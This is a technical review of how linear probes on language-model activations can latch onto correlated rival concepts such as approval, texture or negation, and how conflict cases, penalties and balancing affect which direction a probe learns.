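Two groups worked out this mechanism in 2020, mostly with image classifiers. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. They gave rare combinations, such as blond men, extra weight in training. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst combination, while the largest ones fitted every training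 image but had error rates above 60% on theirs. In a similar test with birds and backgrounds, the best small model had an error rate of 26.6% on its worst combination, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with a noisy feature for the right concept, a nearly noiseless one for the rival, and many incidental features. If there are at least 100 conflict cases but they make up at most one case in 2,001, then with enough incidental features the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly misclassifies at least two thirds of the cases in some group. The proof compares the sizes of the weights that two kinds of classifier need. One that follows the rival has to memorize only the conflict cases, while one that follows the right concept has to memorize every case where noise hides that concept, a constant share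 of the whole set.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that the same thing can happen when the right features predict every label. They noticed that fitting more images takes larger weights, even with the same features. Let A be the size of the weights needed to fit all the cases without the rival, and C the size needed for the conflict cases alone. If the rival's score is always ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

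1 − 2√(C/A) ≤ rival's weight ≤ A/C − 1

When C is 1% of A, the rival's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the rival's score then changes the total by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the label of a case with a margin of 1. When C is 90% of A, the rival's weight is at most 0.11.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found a problem with stopping training early. Even where the maximum-margin classifier doesn't use the rival, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of training) gives the rival influence at the start, and that influence fades very slowly. After t steps, the rival's relative influence is proportional to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. To test this, they copied the agreed images until there were ten for every conflict image. The copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the rival.

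### When reweighting and balancing help

Weighting conflict cases more heavily helps when the probe can't fit every label, because it then has to trade errors on some cases against errors on others. If the probe can fit every label, the extra weighting doesn't help, since a label that the probe already fits doesn't change its weights any further.

For a ridge probe in the example above, a case's influence on the concept weights is proportional to

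1 / (r² + λ/ω)

where r is the length of its incidental part and ω is the weight that the researcher gives it. With r = 10 and λ = 10, making a conflict case count 39 times raises its influence by only 10%. With λ = 100,000, its influence rises about 38-fold. Reweighting therefore needs a strong penalty, or a probe with few dimensions, to have much effect.

Discarding agreed cases helps even when the probe fits every training case. If the researcher in the example keeps the 10 conflict cases and only 10 of the agreed ones, approval no longer predicts the labels and gets no weight. The probe then classifies about 98% of new conflict cases correctly, compared with almost none when it had all 400 cases. It does slightly worse on new agreed cases, where it was almost perfect before. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar effect with the celebrity photographs. A large network trained on a balanced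 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network.

Balancing requires knowing which cases are conflict cases, so it can't protect against an unlisted rival. With several rivals, the set has to be balanced for each of them, as the L8 array is. Counting a case 39 times also multiplies the effect of a wrong label on it by 39.

Later work has found ways to keep all the cases. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) studies a training method that requires a larger margin on conflict cases. The paper proves that this method can reach a low error on every group, no matter how rare conflict cases are, provided the right concept is represented at least as strongly as the rival. But the proof also requires more dimensions than the square of the number of cases.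 For 400 cases that is more than 160,000, far more than the activations discussed here have.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) changes the activations instead, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. This removes the advantage of strongly represented concepts. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on the bird images by 13.5 percentage points without using any information about the rival. It made no significant difference on the paper's one text benchmark, where the rival cue was the presence of negation words. Whitening helps when the model represents the rival more strongly than goodness, but it could do harm in the opposite case.

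### The case for a penalty

Without a penalty, a probe can put enormous weight on directions that have nothing to do with the labels. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the ridge weight on each principal direction of the activations is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target by chance. With 400 cases, a target with a standard deviation of 1 and a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical unpenalized weight is 5, and a penalty of λ = 10 reduces it to 0.02. Emneby and colleagues fitted unpenalized probes to the language model Llama-2-7B and to a small network trained on artificial sequences, and both probes pointed in directions along which the activations barely vary.

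A penalty can also improve the estimated difference between two overlapping concepts. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) cites Hoerl and Kennard's theorem that ridge regression with some λ above zero always gives a smaller average squared error than regression with no penalty. In the example with ρ = 0.95 and 47 cases, the average squared error of the difference between the goodness and approval weights is 0.85 without a penalty, 0.46 with λ = 2 and 0.69 with λ = 10. With 400 cases, however, λ = 10 raises the error from 0.10 to 0.16.

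The best λ therefore depends on the sample, and researchers often choose it by testing predictions on cases they held back. *RAPTOR* (2026) does this to get more stable concept directions from limited data. But if goodness and approval have the same label in most of the held-back cases, the test barely measures how well a direction distinguishes them. One of glmnet's standard options makes this worse, because it selects the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Holding back conflict cases gives a more relevant test.

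Restricting the probe to named candidates is an even stronger constraint, equivalent to an infinite penalty on every other direction, and it is often the most useful one. In the example with 390 agreed and 10 conflict cases, a regression on just the goodness and approval scores can't use incidental features, so it puts all the weight on goodness. However, the probe can then only be a combination of the named concepts. If the model's goodness direction isn't among them, the probe won't find it at any λ.

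### Does the answer come from the cases or the penalty?

A simple check is to refit with several values of λ and see whether the direction changes. With 400 cases and ratings that follow goodness alone, the average ridge weights are:

| λ | Goodness and approval weights at ρ = 0.95 | Goodness and approval weights on a diagonal set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 and 0.16 | 0.49 and 0.49 |
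| 100 | 0.53 and 0.36 | 0.44 and 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 and 0.21 | 0.22 and 0.22 |

At ρ = 0.95, the direction turns steadily towards an even mixture as λ rises, so the penalty is affecting the answer. On the diagonal set, the weights shrink but the direction never changes. A direction that stays the same across λ can therefore come entirely from the penalty.

A researcher can expose this kind of tie by changing the penalty, for example by switching from ridge to the lasso, rescaling one concept's scores, or shrinking the weights towards "all approval" instead of zero. On a diagonal set, each change can move weight between concepts without making the predictions worse. Tibshirani notes that when the data don't determine the weights, some variable always has a positive weight in one best fit and a negative weight in another.

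A more direct check is to fix the goodness weight at zero, refit the other weights without a penalty, and measure how much the squared error rises. For one rival and a true goodness weight of 1, it rises on average by about n(1 − ρ²). For 400 cases at ρ = 0.95, that is 39, far more than chance would produce with noise of variance 1. On a diagonal set, the increase is exactly zero.

This check doesn't work for a probe with more dimensions than cases, which can fit the labels perfectly with or without goodness. Instead, the researcher can hold out some conflict cases, fit probes with different penalties to the rest, and compare their scores on the held-out cases. If the probes give similar scores on ordinary cases but different scores on the held-out ones, the training cases haven't determined the direction. If all the probes' scores follow approval on the held-out cases, the probes have probably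 learned approval rather than goodness, however well they fit the training labels.

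## How close are moral concept directions in real language models?

Ruling out a rival concept takes many more anchor cases when its direction is close to the direction for goodness. Studies from 2026 report cosines of about 0.2 to 0.9 between the directions for moral concepts, but they define the concepts differently, and none measures the angle between goodness and its most obvious rivals.

### Six moral foundations

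The most detailed measurements come from Reblitz-Richardson, who trained probes for six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory treats these concerns as the basis of moral judgment. For each concern, the dataset pairs 40 sentences that involve it with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were trained to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones on 32 of the pairs and tested on the other eight.

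In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine between two moral foundations' probe weights averaged 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. At layer 7, individual pairs ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the foundations' directions are clearly related but far from identical. Averages for two other OLMo models were similar, at 0.22 to 0.29 and 0.19 to 0.24.

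For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was 0.013, although each classified its own test sentences perfectly. So the method doesn't produce overlap by itself. But the overlap between the foundations may come from emotion, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson had no matching set of emotional but non-moral sentences to rule this out.

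The six directions also span five effective dimensions, meaning it takes five principal components to cover 90% of their variance. This is weak evidence that the foundations are distinct, because six directions can span at most five dimensions after subtracting their average, and six random directions would also span five. The result only rules out a single moral direction with small variations.

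In most layers, the directions passed the stability test described earlier. From layer 6 to layer 15, the probes fitted to resampled pairs had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original probe for every foundation except authority at layer 8, where it was 0.792. In layers 0 to 5, the averages were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, only 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed. The test is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees and two different foundations are only about 75 degrees apart.

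### What a cosine of 0.26 would cost

With five rivals at ρ = 0.26, the variance inflation factor is

VIF = (1 + 4 × 0.26) / ((1 − 0.26)(1 + 5 × 0.26)) ≈ 1.2

Using the separate cosines at layer 7 instead of their average gives about 1.15 for care and 1.3 for authority. A researcher who wanted to weigh these six concepts against each other would need only about 20% more cases than if they didn't overlap at all. To pick out one of the six with 10% wrong labels, 26 random cases would be enough. (Both calculations assume that the score correlation equals the cosine.)

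Closeness would hardly affect the number of anchor cases if goodness were no closer to approval, legality and harmlessness than the foundations are to each other. The foundation probes can't establish this, because they separate moral text from neutral text, not good from bad. They need not give a rescue and a robbery opposite scores, since both are moral matters. A model could represent care and loyalty as quite different topics while using nearly the same direction for "good" and "approved of".

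The foundations are also more like parts of goodness than alternatives to it. If a model's goodness direction were the sum of the six foundation directions, its cosine with each would be about 0.62. The VIF would then be infinite instead of 1.2, because the six together would reproduce the goodness direction exactly, like the sixteen directions in the earlier example.

### Ethical theories that steer alike

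Directions for whole ethical theories can be much closer together. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They gave three open models moral dilemmas with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to apply one of the theories. Each theory's direction was the average difference in activations between its instruction and the neutral one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in two of the models and 0.85 in the third.

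Xu and Sun then added these directions to the activations while the models answered new dilemmas, and had another language model score from 0 to 1 how far each answer applied each theory. Prompting for one theory rather than the other changed an answer's score for that theory by 0.74 to 0.98 on average. At the larger of the main test's two strengths, adding one theory's direction rather than the other's changed the score by about 0.03 or less. At the smaller strength, between a fifth and more than half of the answers were identical word for word.

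To explain this, they split the two directions into a shared part s and a difference d, with the Kantian direction equal to s + d and the utilitarian direction equal to s − d. If the two directions have equal length and cosine c, d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of the squared length, which is only 5 to 8% here. The shared part mostly reflects that the prompt asked for some ethical theory. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, and adding them at twice their natural size did move the answers towards the intended tone.

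This is good evidence that a direction named after one concept can mostly represent what that concept shares with another. It is weaker evidence about the angle between the two theories, because that angle depends on the baseline from which the directions are measured. If Xu and Sun had used the average of the two theories as the baseline instead of the neutral instruction, the shared part s would have cancelled, leaving d and −d, which have a cosine of −1.

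The study also comes close to measuring legality. Xu and Sun built directions for requests to take an economic or a legal perspective. The part shared by those two directions had a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by the directions for ethical theories. These directions reflect the kind of reasoning an instruction asks for, so we can't tell from them whether a model represents legal acts and good acts in similar ways.

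*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) covers six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own direction within a small shared subspace, but researchers can substitute one direction for another when they intervene on the model, though some substitutions work better than others. This may be because later layers use only a few dimensions of the activation. Two directions that differ mainly in the other dimensions could then have much the same effect despite a low cosine, and anchor cases might still distinguish them.

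### When a probe for one theory meets another

Another way to measure closeness is to train a probe on one concept and test it on another. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) did this in six models, using scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark turned into questions with two possible answers. The benchmark has separate sections for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on deontology were right on 67% of virtue scenarios, but probes trained on commonsense morality were right on 51% of justice scenarios, which is about chance.

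If the probes had found one general direction for acceptable conduct, they should have transferred much better. Their poor transfer is some evidence that moral concepts can be told apart, but it may also partly mean that the probes learned the templates, because the sections of the benchmark phrase their scenarios differently. When Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. Adding the probe directions to the activations made the models favour answer A or B, but did not make their moral judgments more accurate. The 51% result therefore can't be converted into an angle between commonsense morality and justice.

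The probes also remained confident when they were wrong, so a researcher can't rely on low confidence to reveal that a case is unlike the probe's training cases.

### Virtue, vice and convention

Two studies of moral foundations from January 2026 come closer to the distinctions that matter for anchor cases. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared virtue with vice instead of moral with neutral text. They used pairs of sentences that began the same way but ended differently. In one pair, a person visits an animal shelter and either volunteers or ignores the animals. For each of five foundations, they subtracted the average activation for vice from the average for virtue to get a direction in Llama 3.1.

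They tested each direction by adding it to the activations and checking how a separate probe classified the result. The care direction raised the probability of "care, virtue" by 0.113 and lowered that of "care, vice" by 0.118. But the fairness and loyalty directions also raised the probability of "authority, virtue", and all five directions lowered that of "sanctity, vice". So the foundations overlap, although these shifts can't be converted into cosines between the directions.

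In the sentence pairs, goodness also varies together with several similar concepts. The writing instructions required a word from a moral dictionary, so virtuous endings contain words like "compassion" and vicious endings contain words like "apathy". Pleasant wording therefore predicts the labels almost as well as goodness does, and in many of the pairs social approval probably does too. As anchor cases, these pairs would nearly form a diagonal set.

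Hu and colleagues also trained separate probes on English and Chinese sentences and tested each on the other language. For virtuous conduct related to sanctity, the English probes were about 30 percentage points more accurate on Chinese than the Chinese probes were on English. For care, the Chinese probes transferred better, by about 28 points. If the direction for a single concept depends this much on the language of the training sentences, a cosine measured in English may not hold in Chinese.

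The other study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to comparing morality with convention. It covers 14 models and uses breaches of social norms as a control for breaches of five moral foundations, with about 200 scenarios in each category. Yu and colleagues then scored Reddit posts along the resulting directions. In the seven models without instruction tuning, posts about a foundation scored on average 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations from the social-norm baseline, at whichever layer separated them best.

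The two sets of scores overlap a lot even at the largest of these distances. If both followed bell curves of equal width, a moral post would score higher than a conventional one 69% of the time at a distance of 0.71, and 55% of the time at 0.16. The scores concern the kind of norm at stake, not whether an act is good or whether people approve of it.

Instruction tuning increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced all five distances in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored below the social-norm baseline in a third of the layers before tuning and in 4% after. Researchers should therefore measure closeness in the model and layer they intend to use.

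### How the method changes the cosine

The cosine between two concept directions can vary over most of the range from 0 to 1 depending on the method. The last row of this table comes from Xu and Sun, and the other rows come from Reblitz-Richardson. The final column shows what the VIF for goodness would be if it had five rivals and every pair of the six concepts had that row's cosine.

| Directions | Method | Average cosine | VIF with five rivals |
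|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Probe weights, separate matched neutral texts | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Six moral foundations | Probe weights, separate matched neutral texts | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Six moral foundations | Mean differences, separate matched neutral texts | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Probe weights, one shared set of neutral texts | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| Six moral foundations, five short stories each | Mean differences, one shared set of neutral texts | 0.62 | 2.2 |
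| Two ethical theories | Mean differences, one shared neutral instruction | 0.85–0.90 | 5.6–8.4 |

A shared set of neutral texts creates overlap even between unrelated concepts. Suppose a and b are the average activations for two concepts and n is the average for the neutral texts, all of the same length and perpendicular to each other. The two directions are a − n and b − n, and their cosine is

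|n|² / (|a|² + |n|²) = 0.5

This is close to the 0.53 in the table. The concepts have nothing in common, but both directions point away from the same neutral texts.

Probe weights and mean differences are also different directions. For two bell-shaped groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the groups' averages. This gives less weight to axes along which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1, and the mean differences for two concepts are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The mean differences have a cosine of 0.8, but the probe weights are proportional to (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8. In OLMo-2 1B, the two methods' directions for the same foundation had an average cosine of only 0.67 to 0.72. At layer 0, the average cosine between different foundations was 0.22 with probe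 weights and 0.41 with mean differences.

Noise in the training cases can also change a cosine. If two fitted directions contain independent errors, the errors add to their lengths but not to their overlap, so the cosine between them is too low. If we assume independent errors, a stability of 0.8 would mean that only about 44% of each direction's squared length is signal, and that the cosine of 0.26 would have been about 0.59 without noise. Under the same assumption, however, resampling should have lowered the average cosine from 0.26 to about 0.17, and it fell only to 0.24. The errors in different probes are therefore probably not independent, and the right correction may be much smaller. Errors that the probes share could also have raised the cosine.

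Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of two datasets shows how much the training cases can matter. The second dataset had five short descriptions of moral violations per foundation, which other researchers had written and tested on people. In OLMo-2 7B, the directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the second dataset had average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62. Some of this gap comes from the small number of descriptions and the shared neutral texts. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines across datasets as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset. That seems fair, since chance would give values near 0.02, but the agreement could come from what all moral texts have in common rather than from the individual foundations.

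Finally, a cosine leaves out the threshold between the two labels, which also affects how often two concepts disagree. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for authority and loyalty were close to chance when they classified longer stories about dilemmas. The thresholds were in the wrong place, but the directions still worked, since for every foundation the probe scored the moral story above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs.

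### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published the angle between goodness and social approval, legality or harmlessness in a language model. The most relevant figure may still be the correlation of up to 0.75 that Cho and colleagues found between morality and grammar, because their moral direction separates good actions from bad ones. A correlation of 0.75 gives a VIF of 2.3 when grammar is the only rival, even though grammar has nothing to do with ethics. Approval could easily be closer to goodness than grammar is.

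Training a probe for each concept and comparing the weights would not be enough to measure how close the model's own directions are. If a researcher trained a goodness probe and an approval probe on the same cases, all ones where goodness and approval have the same label, both probes would learn the same weights. Their cosine would be 1, whatever the model's own directions were. If the researcher trained each probe on different cases of this kind, the cosine would be lower, but only because of noise and differences between the texts.

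To get a meaningful cosine, the researcher would need cases that change goodness while holding approval fixed, and others that change approval while holding goodness fixed. Fitting each direction twice, on separate halves of its cases, would then show how much noise there is. If A₁ and A₂ are the two estimates for goodness and B₁ and B₂ the two for approval, and their errors are independent, then

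corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₁) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂))

The researcher should also report the score correlation on the anchor cases, because the VIF depends on it. All of this requires conflict cases, which are good acts that people condemn and bad acts that they applaud, so a researcher has to collect some before using the angle to decide whether they are necessary.

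## What happened when probes were trained on correlated concepts?

No one seems to have trained probes for goodness while varying how often approval or legality agrees with it. But researchers have run similar experiments with sentiment and topic, shape and texture, truth and negation, and harmfulness and refusal. They knew which concept the labels matched, so they could check whether a probe had learned that concept or the other one in the pair.

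### Sentences with a chosen correlation

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They wrote a small grammar that generates sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could set the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, to any level by using some sentences more often than others.

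The researchers used about 380,000 training sentences to fit logistic-regression probes to the activations of a middle layer in each of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then measured how closely each probe's scores followed the true labels on about 1,000 new sentences in which the properties were uncorrelated.

The probes did about equally well for training correlations from 0 to 0.5 and got worse beyond that. Up to 0.9, they still did better than all the methods that look for concepts without labels. At a correlation of 1, Mueller and colleagues don't expect any method to separate two concepts without further assumptions, though a couple of examples in which the concepts differ would be enough in theory. One method that learns from the differences between pairs of texts performed the same at all correlations up to 1, but worse than the probes did at moderate correlations.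 It relies on the assumption that only a few concepts change between two texts.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why the probes got worse. If both labels are evenly split, their correlation is 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of sentences that are conflict cases. A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that 5% of the sentences are conflict cases, which is probably thousands in a training set this large. With that many, the variance inflation factor of 5.3 would hardly matter.

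A likelier explanation is that the model's scores are noisy measures of the concepts. Suppose each score is the concept's true value, with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance s². If the labels follow one concept and a rival has a correlation of ρ with it, a regression on the two scores gives the rival a weight of

ρs² / (1 − ρ² + s²)

times the weight of the right concept. Without noise, this is zero for any ρ below 1. With s² = 0.25, it rises as follows:

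| Correlation in training | Rival's weight relative to the right concept's | Correlation of the probe's score with the right concept on balanced cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

The last column barely changes up to 0.5 and then falls increasingly fast, which resembles what happened to the probes. These numbers assume unlimited data, so adding sentences with the same correlation would not improve them. The rival concept gets weight because it helps predict the training labels, making up for information that the noise hides. This becomes a problem only on cases where the correlation no longer holds.

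The number of conflict cases needed to choose between two named concepts doesn't depend on how many agreed cases come with them. But if the model's scores are noisy, a fitted probe also needs conflict cases to make up a large enough share of its training set. For example, a probe for goodness trained on hundreds of conflict cases and many thousands of agreed ones could still rely heavily on approval.

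Mueller and colleagues also tested each probe on the concepts it was not supposed to detect. When the training concepts were uncorrelated, the probes were accurate on their own concept and no better than chance on the others. A researcher could check a goodness probe the same way, by testing whether it predicts approval on a set of cases where the two are uncorrelated. Goodness may be harder to isolate than the properties in this experiment, because sentences from a small grammar often contain a word that reveals the answer, such as "remarkable" for positive sentiment.

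### Digits with misleading textures

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the share of images that were conflict cases. They drew handwritten digits in ten textures, one belonging to each digit, and always used the digit as the label. In some training sets the texture matched the digit only 10% of the time, which is chance, and in others it always matched.

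They then fitted logistic-regression probes to ten kinds of image features, including those of several pretrained networks, two untrained networks and the raw pixels. A second experiment used photographs of objects with a texture laid over each one. The conflict images in the tests combined an object from one class with the texture of another:

| Training images whose texture matches | Accuracy on new digits with the same match rate | Accuracy on conflict digits | Accuracy on conflict photographs |
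|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 11.4% |

The last row is a diagonal set, like those of Scimeca and colleagues. The digit probes were less accurate than guessing because they predicted the texture's class 97.5% of the time. When a quarter of the training images were conflict cases, the probes recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on digits and three quarters on photographs. When half were conflict cases, they recovered about 86% on both.

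Having texture and class conflict in a quarter of the cases may help this much partly because there are ten classes. Identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits of information, and a texture that matches the class 75% of the time provides only 1.7. With only two labels, "good" and "bad", conflict in a quarter of the cases leaves a correlation of 0.5, about where the sentence probes began to get worse.

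Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably show which concept a probe had found. It rose as the probes relied more on texture, so a researcher using it to choose between training sets would have picked the diagonal one. In one comparison with photographs, two probes on the same vision transformer were both about 89% accurate on ordinary images, but one classified 72.5% of the conflict images correctly and the other 3.7%.

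The labels contained no errors, so a single conflict image would have been enough to show whether they were based on digit or texture. Yet even when a quarter of the training images were conflict images, the probes got the digit wrong in more than 60% of new conflict images.

Even the probes trained with a 10% match rate got only 58.9% of conflict digits right, so much of the remaining error came from the features themselves. These probes did best when a linear probe could easily read the digit's shape from the features. More conflict cases would not help much if the model barely represents the right concept in linear form.

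Park and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty by a factor of 1,000, and conflict accuracy fell as the match rate rose at every strength. They also reduced the features to 128 dimensions, which makes it harder for a probe to fit conflict cases through their incidental features. At a 75% match rate, accuracy on conflict digits was 37.5%, almost the same as before the reduction. Incidental features were therefore probably not the main problem, although 128 dimensions may still be enough for a probe to memorize some images.

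The strength of the texture mattered more. When the texture always matched in training, accuracy on conflict photographs was 28.2% with the faintest texture and 7.8% with the strongest. This fits the earlier argument that a probe puts more weight on whichever concept the model represents more strongly.

Park and colleagues also tried degrading the training images while texture still matched class perfectly. Conflict accuracy was only 3.8% on digits and 5.6% on photographs. Harder training cases therefore don't help if the rival still predicts every label. Similarly, describing the robbery more vaguely would not help separate goodness from approval.

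In experiments on whole networks instead of probes, later training could undo the benefit of conflict cases. Networks that had first learned from photographs with a 10% match rate got 30.5% of conflict images right. Their accuracy fell to 4.7% after one pass through photographs whose texture strongly predicted the class, and to zero after 48 passes. A probe fitted afresh to all its cases doesn't depend on their order. But a researcher who keeps updating a probe or a model with agreed cases could gradually lose the distinction between goodness and similar concepts.

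### Probes that never saw their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained image probes without any example of the target concept. These probes were almost as accurate as ordinary ones and pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the two probes for the same concept. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

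The ordinary probes seem to rely heavily on context. The images that the "car" probe scored highest showed roads, vegetation and buildings as well as cars. Replacing the backgrounds with random images lowered the probes' average accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this drop may come from the artificial look of the edited images. But the accuracy of probes trained to respond to the part of the image containing the object fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, so they did worse than the ordinary probes on the original images but better on the edited ones.

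Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 10 to 250. Probes fitted by logistic regression kept improving, while directions computed as a difference of averages were accurate with few examples but did not improve with more.

Adding cases alone doesn't make a difference of averages any purer. Suppose goodness and approval scores are each +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, and they have opposite signs in a share q of cases. The average approval score is then 1 − 2q among good acts and −(1 − 2q) among bad ones, so the difference of averages contains an approval component 1 − 2q times as large as its goodness component. With 5% conflict cases, this ratio is 0.9, whether there are 100 cases or 100,000. It reaches zero only when half the cases are conflict cases. This matters for research on moral concepts because Cho and colleagues and Hu and colleagues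 both computed their directions this way. Cho and colleagues could cancel the effect of grammar by balancing their sentences, but the effect of any rival concept they did not balance would remain.

### Truth and negation

Researchers looking for a truth direction in language models unintentionally created a diagonal set. They trained probes on true affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false versions of them. The probes worked well on new affirmative statements but often failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

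Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. They found two directions that both separate true from false affirmative statements, with the true ones further along. When statements contain "not", this order holds along one direction but reverses along the other. No number of affirmative statements is enough to distinguish the two directions.

To see what a probe does with such statements, call the stable part g and the reversing part r. The difference between the average activations of true and false statements is then proportional to g + r for affirmative statements and to g − r for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements by a difference of averages points along g + r. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false ones is proportional to

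(g + r)·(g − r) = |g|² − |r|²

The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly on average if the model represents the stable part more strongly than the reversing part, and backwards if the reversing part is stronger.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. A direction fitted to both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If the two directions are equally long, the part that changes sign between them accounts for about 71% of each one's squared length.

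The same algebra gives a rough idea of how many negated statements the training set would need. If a share f of the statements is negated, with true and false ones evenly split, the difference of averages points along g + (1 − 2f)r. When g and r are perpendicular, this ranks negated statements correctly on average if

(1 − 2f)|r|² < |g|²

For the proportions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, f has to be above about 29%. A probe fitted by logistic regression could probably work with a lower f, since the fitting can reduce the weight on the reversing part when the probe makes errors.

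Conflict cases also need labels. Vicidomini looked for the main direction of difference in a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, without labels for truth or negation. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the reversing direction and 0.157 with the stable one. Conflict cases make both directions detectable, but a method that doesn't use labels may return the stronger one. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recovered the subspace that contains both directions without labels, which avoids having to pick one too early.

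Schouten and Bloem also explain how probe weights and mean differences can point in different directions, as happened with the moral foundations. If another concept is correlated with truth and the model doesn't represent the two at right angles, the direction that best separates true from false statements can differ from the direction an activation moves when a statement becomes true.

### The effect of the layer and the model

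Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked nearly all negated statements in the wrong order, putting false ones above true ones. The probes in the middle layers ranked negated statements well.

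The relative strength of the two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the stable direction accounted for more than the reversing one. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, a difference of averages would need about 37% negated statements at layer 7, and none where the stable direction is stronger.

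Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the model happened to be in transition between the two directions at that layer. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each simple fact also changed the direction a new probe learned, making it almost perpendicular in many layers to the direction learned without the question.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on the negated statements for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Any score above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low threshold, but in the more capable models four kinds of probe, including a nonlinear one, gave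 nearly the same results.

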